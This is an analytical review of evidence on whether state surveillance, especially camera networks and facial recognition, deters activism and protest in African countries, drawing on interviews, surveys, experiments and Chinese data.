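Nerima Wako, who runs the Kenyan youth organisation Siasa Place, declined to answer some questions from an Index on Censorship reporter, saying that the answers would endanger her life. This is a rarer kind of evidence because the reporter saw the self-censorship happen. Wako also said that surveillance had become "massive".

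The Zimbabwean evidence is similar but less detailed. Bulawayo24 reports that the research group Intelwatch found self-censorship and a decline in investigative reporting, and that many survivors of surveillance and brutality were too frightened or traumatised to describe their experiences. Mudau's *The ramifications of communication surveillance laws on human rights* also concludes that fear of surveillance chills political participation in Zimbabwe, but bases this on legal research.

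#### CIPESA's work on AI

CIPESA, the organisation Wakabi runs, studied AI more broadly in *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Africa* (2025), which covers 14 countries, including eight of the 11 in the 2026 report. The researchers reviewed earlier literature and interviewed specialists. They concluded that AI surveillance had led to widespread privacy violations and a chilling effect.

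CIPESA's summary follows this finding with an example in which supporters of the Rwandan government used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to mass-produce social media messages that looked like genuine public support. This may well drown out critics, but it does not involve watching them, so the example does not illustrate the finding.

This is probably the study that Global Voices said documented a "measurable retreat" of expression and assembly. A literature review and interviews can show that people believe there has been a retreat, but they cannot measure one.

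CIPESA found that the effects of AI depend heavily on a country's politics. It places Senegal among the countries more likely to use AI well, and Egypt and Rwanda among those where governments may use it for repression. If that is right, the same surveillance cameras could frighten activists much more in Egypt than in Senegal.

Some of this literature is also less independent than it looks. An earlier study published on Africa Portal covered activists and journalists in 11 African countries, seven of which the 2026 report also covers. Its statement that surveillance leads to self-censorship and drives some people out of online debate appears almost word for word in the study by Kakaire and colleagues, so counting the two as separate findings would overstate the evidence.

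### People who carried on

Many of the people in these studies kept working. One prominent Zimbabwean posted information for people in civil society, government and business who were afraid to publish it themselves. About a third of this person's tweets came from others. The woman whose partner was an agent still went to the demonstration. In Uganda, Badebye covered the 2026 election without official accreditation. Walunyolo began moving around with colleagues, who were then able to report his arrest by soldiers and police.

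None of the activists quoted in the two articles says that surveillance made them more determined, but the Zimbabwean who posted for others took on extra risk because they were afraid. That case does not fit the simple account that more surveillance means less activism.

Studies outside Africa have also found mixed responses to surveillance. Stevens and colleagues cite Nathan Stephens Griffin's research on British environmentalists whom undercover police had spied on. Stephens Griffin preferred the word "derailing" to "chilling", because the activists changed their plans but did not give up. *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects* (Levy, 2022) describes American lorry drivers whose vehicles had to carry devices that logged their hours. Some left the industry, while others tampered with the devices or found ways to avoid detection.

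Surveillance can weaken a movement even if none of its core members leaves. A Zimbabwean who works only with people linked by a "chain of trust" is still an activist, but a movement that admits only trusted friends cannot hold a mass protest.

Ruth Adong, who ran the business desk at the Ugandan radio station Sanyu FM, told the Reuters Institute after the election that she was giving up reporting for less risky work.

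### Why people hold back

Legal scholars disagree about why surveillance has a chilling effect. The older explanation is that people fear punishment, so they weigh the benefit of speaking against the risk of a penalty and keep quiet if the risk is too high. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces this explanation to a 1978 article by the American scholar Frederick Schauer.

Levy puts more weight on uncertainty about who is watching. Many of the lorry drivers wrongly believed that the devices sent data to the police in real time. The devices did send some data to employers, and the drivers could not easily tell who received what. The Kenyan protesters who gave up their smartphones because they suspected Safaricom of tracking them were in a similar position.

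Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University in Canada, argues that chilling effects work mainly through conformity. When people feel watched and are unsure how to behave, they do what they think others expect. According to the abstract of his article in the Berkman Klein Center's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021), they sometimes stay silent, but more often they say and do what is socially acceptable. Kaminski and Witnov add in *The Conforming Effect* (2015) that people may conform without noticing.

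The explanations lead to different predictions. If fear of punishment is the cause, people should speak more freely once the arrests stop, even if the cameras stay. If uncertainty is the cause, publishing exactly what the police record and who sees it should help. Penney's theory implies that many people would keep conforming even if they expected no punishment.

#### What the interviews support

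Fear of punishment is the explanation that best fits the African interviews, although people mostly feared unlawful punishment by the state. Zimbabweans spoke of abduction and enforced disappearance, and several people were afraid for their families. Schauer, by contrast, wrote about people deterred by law.

Uncertainty better explains the loss of trust. Activists can rarely prove that a colleague is an informer, but they cannot rule it out either. Murray and colleagues think this doubt adds to the suspicion.

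There is less evidence for conformity as an explanation. One Zimbabwean said that people "would rather just conform" to keep their families safe, which is again fear of punishment. Adong gave a better example, in which journalists changed what they said rather than going silent. She said that Ugandan newsrooms had adopted the language of the police and army and now call protests "riots". But she attributed this to years of intimidation, so fear could also explain it.

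Interviews are a poor test of Penney's theory because people cannot describe a change they have not noticed. Chen (2026) points out in *Book review* that Penney's book on the subject also relies heavily on American cases. Levy raises the further difficulty that some people cannot conform. An opposition leader whom every police officer recognises will attract attention even if she behaves like everyone else.

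In Justin Hendrix's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney says that a threat chills more when it is aimed at a particular person and when the watcher has power over that person. Everyone in the Ugandan and Zimbabwean sample had reason to feel personally targeted, so the interviews have no comparison group that could confirm this. If Penney is right, a camera that films everybody should frighten an activist less than a phone call from an intelligence officer. Police can make cameras feel more like a personal threat by announcing that they are using footage to find protesters, as they did in Kampala in November 2020.

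Zimbabwean officials have made surveillance feel personal in other ways. When one activist went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers asked about her social media posts. In 2007 the state secretly filmed Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop who criticised the government, in his bedroom, and the pictures appeared on prime-time news. He resigned and stopped commenting on politics. Stevens and colleagues treat such episodes as deliberate attempts to intimidate. The archbishop's case is their clearest example of camera surveillance silencing a critic, though it involved a hidden camera aimed at one man rather than a network of street cameras.

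### How far the interviews can be trusted

The interviews cannot show how common the chilling effect is, because Murray and colleagues looked for people who believed the state had watched them and then asked for examples of changed behaviour. They call it striking that most interviewees in both countries reported similar effects, but this is less surprising in a sample chosen this way.

People missing from the sample could bias it in either direction. Those who quit activism altogether or were too frightened to talk may be the most affected by surveillance. Activists who never worried about surveillance are also missing, and including them would make the chilling effect look smaller. The 44 interviews can't establish which group is larger.

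Self-reports are also hard to check. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar whom Murray and colleagues quote, pointed out that nobody can know for certain what people would have said without surveillance. He added that taking people at their word would let anyone claim to have been chilled. Murray and colleagues answer that many separate accounts form a pattern. This makes it less likely that people invented their accounts, but activists who hear the same stories may come to explain their own behaviour the same way. The most convincing accounts involve a sacrifice, such as the artist's lost income.

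Another problem is how the quotations were edited. In the article by Stevens and colleagues, the woman starts "seeing shadows" after finding her partner at the demonstration. In the other article, the same words follow a remark that stories about comrades under surveillance had made her anxious. Both may be true, but someone who read only one article would get a different idea of what frightened her than someone who read only the other.

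#### Separating cameras from other surveillance

Murray and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of one surveillance technique from another. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe face informers, phone interception and physical surveillance together, and the researchers wanted to study that experience as a whole. They argue that the findings still apply to newer technology because the effects come from the fear of being watched and of the consequences.

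Different surveillance tools give people reason to fear different things, so street cameras could plausibly have caused some of the changes that people described, but not others.

| Change | What people mainly feared | Could street cameras cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Softening posts and broadcasts | Monitoring of social media and television | Unlikely, because street cameras do not show what people publish |
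| Distrusting colleagues and relatives | Informers | Unlikely, because a camera cannot pose as a friend |
| Changing phones or numbers | Interception | No |
| Holding smaller protests | Informers leaking the plans | Unlikely, because police can pick out faces more easily in a small crowd |
| Losing confidential sources | Interception and identity registers | Possibly, if a camera covers the meeting place |
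| Avoiding known activists | Being associated with them | Yes, because cameras can record who visits whom |

The finding that applies best to cameras is that people are reluctant to be seen with activists. Someone who already avoids an opposition politician for fear of being linked to him has more reason to do so if a camera covers the politician's door. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to ask people about particular places and tools, and include people who have never been targets.

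#### The shared author

Wakabi took part in both the interviews and the 2026 report, but that is no reason to dismiss either. The interviews appeared almost three years before the report, six other researchers worked on them, and British public research funds paid for the work. Still, he was probably drawing at least partly on the interviews when he described the chilling effect in 2026. Paul Kimumwe, his colleague at CIPESA, co-wrote both the article by Murray and colleagues and the study of 80 Ugandan media workers. Much of the African interview evidence therefore comes from a small group of researchers, and the 2026 report's statements about chilling are not independent confirmation of what the same people found earlier.

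## What surveys, experiments and cross-country statistics show

The interviews show that some activists hold back because they fear surveillance, but estimating how many people do so requires a survey of the general population. Finding out whether surveillance is the cause requires an experiment, or statistics from places that are similar except for their cameras. Researchers have tried all of these methods, though almost never on street cameras in Africa.

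### How free people feel to speak

Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews representative samples of Africans face to face, covered eight of the 11 countries in its latest round. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) reports on 50,961 interviews in 38 countries between January 2024 and September 2025. Algeria and Egypt last took part in 2015, and the network lists no survey in Rwanda, so there are no current figures for these three countries, where criticising the government is risky.

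| Country | Completely free to say what they think | Completely or somewhat free | Think powerful people could find out how they voted | Change since 2019/2021 in share who consider the media free | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 23% | 50% | 42% | −22 points | June–July 2024 |
| Mauritius | 28% | 63% | 38% | −17 | April–May 2024 |
| Mozambique | 30% | 56% | 37% | −14 | July–September 2025 |
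| Zimbabwe | 32% | 64% | 21% | +1 | June 2024 |
| Kenya | 46% | 73% | 29% | −7 | April–May 2024 |
| Uganda | 49% | 80% | 23% | +10 | January–February 2024 |
| Senegal | 60% | 82% | 26% | −1 | February–March 2025 |
| Zambia | 60% | 78% | 21% | +22 | July 2024 |

Across the countries in the table, higher spending on camera networks does not consistently go with fewer people feeling completely free to speak. Nigeria and Mauritius, the two biggest spenders, do have the smallest shares of people who feel this way, which looks like a chilling effect. But Zambia's network cost nearly as much as Kenya's, and 60% of Zambians feel completely free. Many of Nigeria's cameras have not worked for years, which also weakens the case for a chilling effect there.

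Changes over time fit even less well. Uganda and Zambia greatly expanded their camera networks between 2019 and 2022, and in both countries more people now consider the media free. In Zambia, the opposition's victory in the 2021 election probably explains much of the improvement. A change of government can evidently outweigh whatever effect the cameras have.

Over a decade of Afrobarometer surveys in 28 countries, the share of people who feel at least somewhat free to say what they think fell from 75% in 2014/2015 to 67% in 2016/2018, and was 68% in the latest round. Uganda bought its main surveillance network, and Zambia finished its own, only after that fall.

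Okello and colleagues found only modest differences between town and country in how free people feel to speak. Villages have few cameras, so this suggests that cameras are not the main reason for caution, although villagers may have their own reasons, such as a local chief or party official who knows everyone. Poverty made a bigger difference, with 58% of the poorest group feeling at least somewhat free to speak compared with 78% of the best-off.

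The question about voting comes closest to measuring whether people feel watched. In Nigeria, 42% of people think that powerful people could find out how they voted. They must be thinking of something other than street cameras, which cannot film inside a polling booth.

Survey answers may also overstate how free people feel, because someone who fears the state has a reason to tell an interviewer that she feels free. Nor does feeling free to speak mean that people speak out. Afrobarometer's *Zimbabweans support media's watchdog role* (2025) reports that most Zimbabweans feel free to say what they think, but only a few use traditional or social media to express their views. Some of the rest may be afraid, and some may not want to.

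The Kenyan figures predate the protests of June 2024 and the abductions that followed, so they cannot show how either affected people. National samples also include few activists. Although 80% of Ugandans say they feel at least somewhat free to speak, the opposition politicians and human rights defenders whom Murray and colleagues interviewed could still be censoring themselves severely.

### Accepting surveillance for security

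Many Africans would accept some surveillance if it made them safer. In the Afrobarometer survey round that ended in 2018, 43% of respondents would let the government monitor private communications for security, while 53% defended the right to communicate in private. The wording probably encouraged support for monitoring. In Uganda's next round, according to IHSN (2021), a catalogue of household surveys, the statement described the purpose of monitoring as "to make sure that people are not plotting violence" and did not mention the risk of abuse.

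Opinions varied widely between countries. More than two thirds of Zimbabweans supported private communication, compared with at most about a third of Senegalese, according to the Ugandan magazine The Independent. Zimbabweans have more reason to expect their government to spy on its critics, so willingness to accept monitoring may reflect trust in the authorities more than indifference to privacy. Fear also matters, since Afrobarometer (2020) found that many East Africans feared extremist violence, even where attacks were infrequent, and would accept limits on their privacy.

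*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2019 online survey in which 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people who thought it improved security were more likely to accept it. Nobody appears to have put similar questions to a representative sample in any of the 11 African countries. A useful poll there would ask whether people know of cameras nearby, whether they believe the cameras can recognise them, and whether they have avoided a meeting or protest because of the cameras.

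### Experiments on surveillance and dissent

Some Afrobarometer interviewees believe that the government sent the interviewer. In *Quieted by Questions*, Kikuta and Kurosawa used this mistake to study how apparent surveillance affects protest in Africa. They suspected that people who took the visit for state surveillance would then stay away from protests. Afrobarometer selects interviewees at random, and some interviewers seem more official than others for reasons that probably have nothing to do with local politics. Kikuta and Kurosawa also used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changes over time in a group that experiences something and a group that does not.

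*Quieted by Questions* reports that survey interviews raised the likelihood of protest by 538% of its earlier average where nobody thought the government was behind the survey, and lowered it by 458% where everyone thought so. A likelihood cannot fall below zero, so the second figure makes sense only as a comparison with a much higher level that protests would otherwise have reached, or as a statistical model's projection for an extreme case. Percentages also become very large when the earlier average is tiny, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

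This evidence is unusually relevant because the outcome was actual protest in Africa. But an official-looking visitor who asks about politics and writes down the answers is more personal than a surveillance camera, and Penney expects personal threats to chill more. The effect also came mainly from what Kikuta and Kurosawa call non-liberal democracies, and was different or even reversed under other kinds of government, so it may not hold in all 11 countries, which range from Mauritius to Egypt.

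Frightening people can also backfire. In a nationally representative survey experiment with 1,920 Ugandans, Curtice and Behlendorf, in *Street-level Repression*, found that police repression reduced support for the police and increased dissent. They studied repression, not surveillance, and a camera gives people less to be outraged about than a beating does. Expressing dissent in a survey is also less risky than marching. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that frightening Ugandans always stops them from protesting.

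#### The experiment in Kazakhstan

Outside Africa, Karpa (2026) tested self-censorship directly in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. In November 2023, he surveyed 5,025 people online in Kazakhstan, where hundreds of people had died during mass protests less than two years earlier. He reminded one randomly chosen group that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Another group read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither message. Everyone then answered a mix of sensitive and harmless questions.

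The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 4.2 points for questions about domestic politics. The effect was larger for people who regularly followed foreign media (6.1 points) than for everyone else (0.9 points). Karpa argues that well-informed people have a clearer idea of which topics are dangerous. If he is right, African journalists and activists may react more strongly to surveillance than the general public.

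The three points are the effect of only one extra reminder, since people in the control group also lived with censorship and internet monitoring. Anyone who had long ago learned to avoid political questions would have avoided them in all three groups, so the experiment could not detect their silence.

The promise of confidentiality had no detectable effect, perhaps because people did not believe it. This matters for the 2026 report's recommendations, because a new law that limits how long police keep footage may not reassure protesters who expect the police to ignore it.

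Karpa's reminder concerned the internet, and skipping a question is a much smaller sacrifice than missing a march. An African version about cameras would also need a large sample. Suppose that 20% of people would join a protest and that a reminder about cameras lowered this to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,600 people

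in each group. Afrobarometer's Ugandan sample in its eighth round had 1,200 people in total.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed statistics on facial recognition and protest come from China, where a public database lists millions of government contracts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) identified about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. They matched the contracts to news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

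They first found that unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a unit based on how much a figure usually varies), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about 0.43 standard deviations.

This reverse causation can mislead researchers in two ways. In an invented example, a restless city has 40 protests a year and a quiet one has 10. The restless city buys cameras, which cut its protests to 30. A researcher who compared the two cities would conclude that cameras encourage protest, because the city with cameras still has three times as many. Comparing the restless city with its own past could instead exaggerate the cameras' effect, because governments tend to buy cameras after an unusually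 turbulent year, and the next year is often calmer even without them.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether unrest breaks out on a given day, and the police cannot control them. The researchers estimated how strongly favourable weather increased unrest in prefectures that had bought different amounts of facial recognition. Their main result, with unrest and weather both in standard deviations, is

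effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is how far a prefecture's past security purchases of facial recognition were above the average, again in standard deviations. At the average, *A* is 0 and the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation above it, the effect is 0.69, which is a quarter smaller.

When the researchers measured facial recognition and cameras together, the same increase cut the weather's effect by at least half. High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks did not reduce it either, which suggests that police use of the software mattered, not just the prefecture's wealth or modernity.

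The basic estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Some estimates with extra controls are significant at the 5% level, as is the estimate for facial recognition combined with cameras.

This is better evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest than anything available for the 11 African countries. But it does not show whether the reduction is a chilling effect, with people staying at home out of fear. The number of events would also fall if the police identified organisers and arrested them before they could hold another protest.

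The result may also depend on conditions that few African police forces can match. One Chinese contract specified a system covering at least 30 million people. Police departments that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, where they could process the software's output. In Uganda, by contrast, most cameras outside greater Kampala were not sending pictures to the national command centre in early 2022. Such a network may be more like the Chinese cameras that had no detectable effect on their own.

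### When governments import the technology

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues extended this research to other countries. They used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215. The main analysis covers only the world's 100 largest economies, which probably excludes Rwanda and Mauritius. It gives one estimate for autocracies and weak democracies worldwide, with no separate estimate for Africa.

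In these countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year by about 7 percentage points. Adjusting for trade, national income and each country's long-term trend increased the estimate to nearly 10 points. For smart city deals alone, the estimates were 4 to 6 points. During unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and autocracies did not buy more American surveillance AI.

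The estimate's meaning depends on what counts as unrest. The Chinese study counted protests, demands and threats, but this one counted 12 types of event, including assaults, fights and mass violence. The Westgate attack and the murders of prominent Ugandans would probably count, and the Kenyan and Ugandan governments both cited security when they bought cameras afterwards. The estimate is good evidence that governments buy surveillance technology during periods of unrest, but it does not show that they were responding to protest in particular.

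#### Whether imports weaken democracy

Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government that wants more control buys surveillance equipment and weakens elections at the same time. They do not argue that the technology caused the decline. Imports of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

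Of 21 countries that imported an above-median amount from China during periods of high unrest, only one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in this direction about one time in nine, which is too often to draw a conclusion from 44 countries.

### Chinese supply and African demand

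Researchers disagree about how much China drives these purchases. Wakabi and Roberts emphasise the loans that oblige governments to buy Chinese equipment. Jili puts more weight on what African governments want, the many sellers on the world market, and ways of governing that predate the cameras. Zimbabwe's reliance on informers is an example of the last.

The timing of the purchases supports Jili's argument. Sales rise in the same year as unrest in the buyer's country, which there would be little reason to expect if Chinese lenders and salesmen were the main cause. Beraja and colleagues found that imports of Chinese weapons rise in a similar way, while Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction does not. This looks more like governments seeking means of control than China paying more attention to unstable countries.

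The researchers also found no sign that countries that receive more Chinese aid are more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. This is some evidence against the emphasis on finance, but the estimate is imprecise, and an extra standard deviation of aid could raise the chance of a deal by up to 10 percentage points or lower it by nearly as much. Total aid is also a crude measure of whether a bank offered a country's police a loan for cameras, although separate tests on different kinds of Chinese finance gave similar results.

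Other results suggest supply matters too. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after the researchers allowed for the pattern in other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias. Three of the 23 American companies in the data restrict sales to certain governments or police forces, but China's exports already followed a similar, though weaker, pattern before the first of these restrictions in 2018. Chinese products may suit such governments better, or the Chinese government may subsidise the sales. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

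Uganda and Zambia borrowed from Western banks to buy Chinese cameras, and Egypt chose American ones for its new capital, so African governments don't always need Chinese credit or Chinese suppliers. But cheaper Chinese credit probably lets some of them build larger networks than they could otherwise afford.

Demand therefore seems to better explain when governments buy cameras, and supply to better explain whom they buy from. Nobody has shown how many African governments would have gone without cameras if China had offered no loans. Researchers could study a cut in Chinese lending unrelated to African politics, such as one caused by a change in a bank's own budget, and see whether governments dropped their camera projects or found another lender.

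### How to isolate the effect of cameras

Researchers could measure how cameras affect protest by following a network as it spreads. Contractors cannot install thousands of cameras at once, so some districts get them months or years before others. The researchers would compare the change in protest turnout in districts that had just received cameras with the change in districts that were still waiting. Suppose that average turnout fell from 1,000 to 800 in the districts with new cameras and from 1,000 to 950 in the others. The estimated effect would be

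(800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −150 people per protest.

Comparing districts that receive cameras with districts that don't yet have them works only if turnout in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the government started with the most rebellious districts, reverse causation would bias the comparison. It would be better if the government had installed cameras first where fibre-optic cables already ran, and best if it had chosen the order by lottery. Researchers should check that turnout in the two groups moved in parallel before the cameras arrived, and should not use districts that already have cameras as the comparison group, because people there may still be adjusting to them.

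Protesters might move from a square with cameras to one without. Counting only the first square would then overstate the cameras' effect on turnout, so researchers would have to count people across the whole city. They would need independent counts, since police have reason to understate a crowd, and they should delete any photographs that police could use to identify people.

The timing of a fall in turnout could help show whether fear or arrests caused it. If turnout falls after the government announces the cameras but before it switches them on, fear is the likely explanation, because the police cannot yet have used them to catch anyone. If turnout falls only after a wave of arrests, the arrests may be keeping people away. Interviews with a random sample of residents, including people who never protest, would show whether they had noticed the cameras.

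Kenya plans to use facial recognition in six cities. Nairobi and Mombasa already have cameras, so adding recognition there in stages could show whether the software has effects beyond those of ordinary filming. Six cities are too few for a reliable comparison, so researchers would have to compare districts within them. They would also need installation dates and records of when each camera was working, which governments rarely publish.

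A survey experiment would be quicker, but reminding people in a repressive country that the police may be watching could itself keep them from protesting. Kikuta and Kurosawa's results suggest that even an ordinary interview can have this effect. Researchers could avoid adding to the fear by studying how people respond to warnings that police have already issued, as Uganda's did in November 2020.
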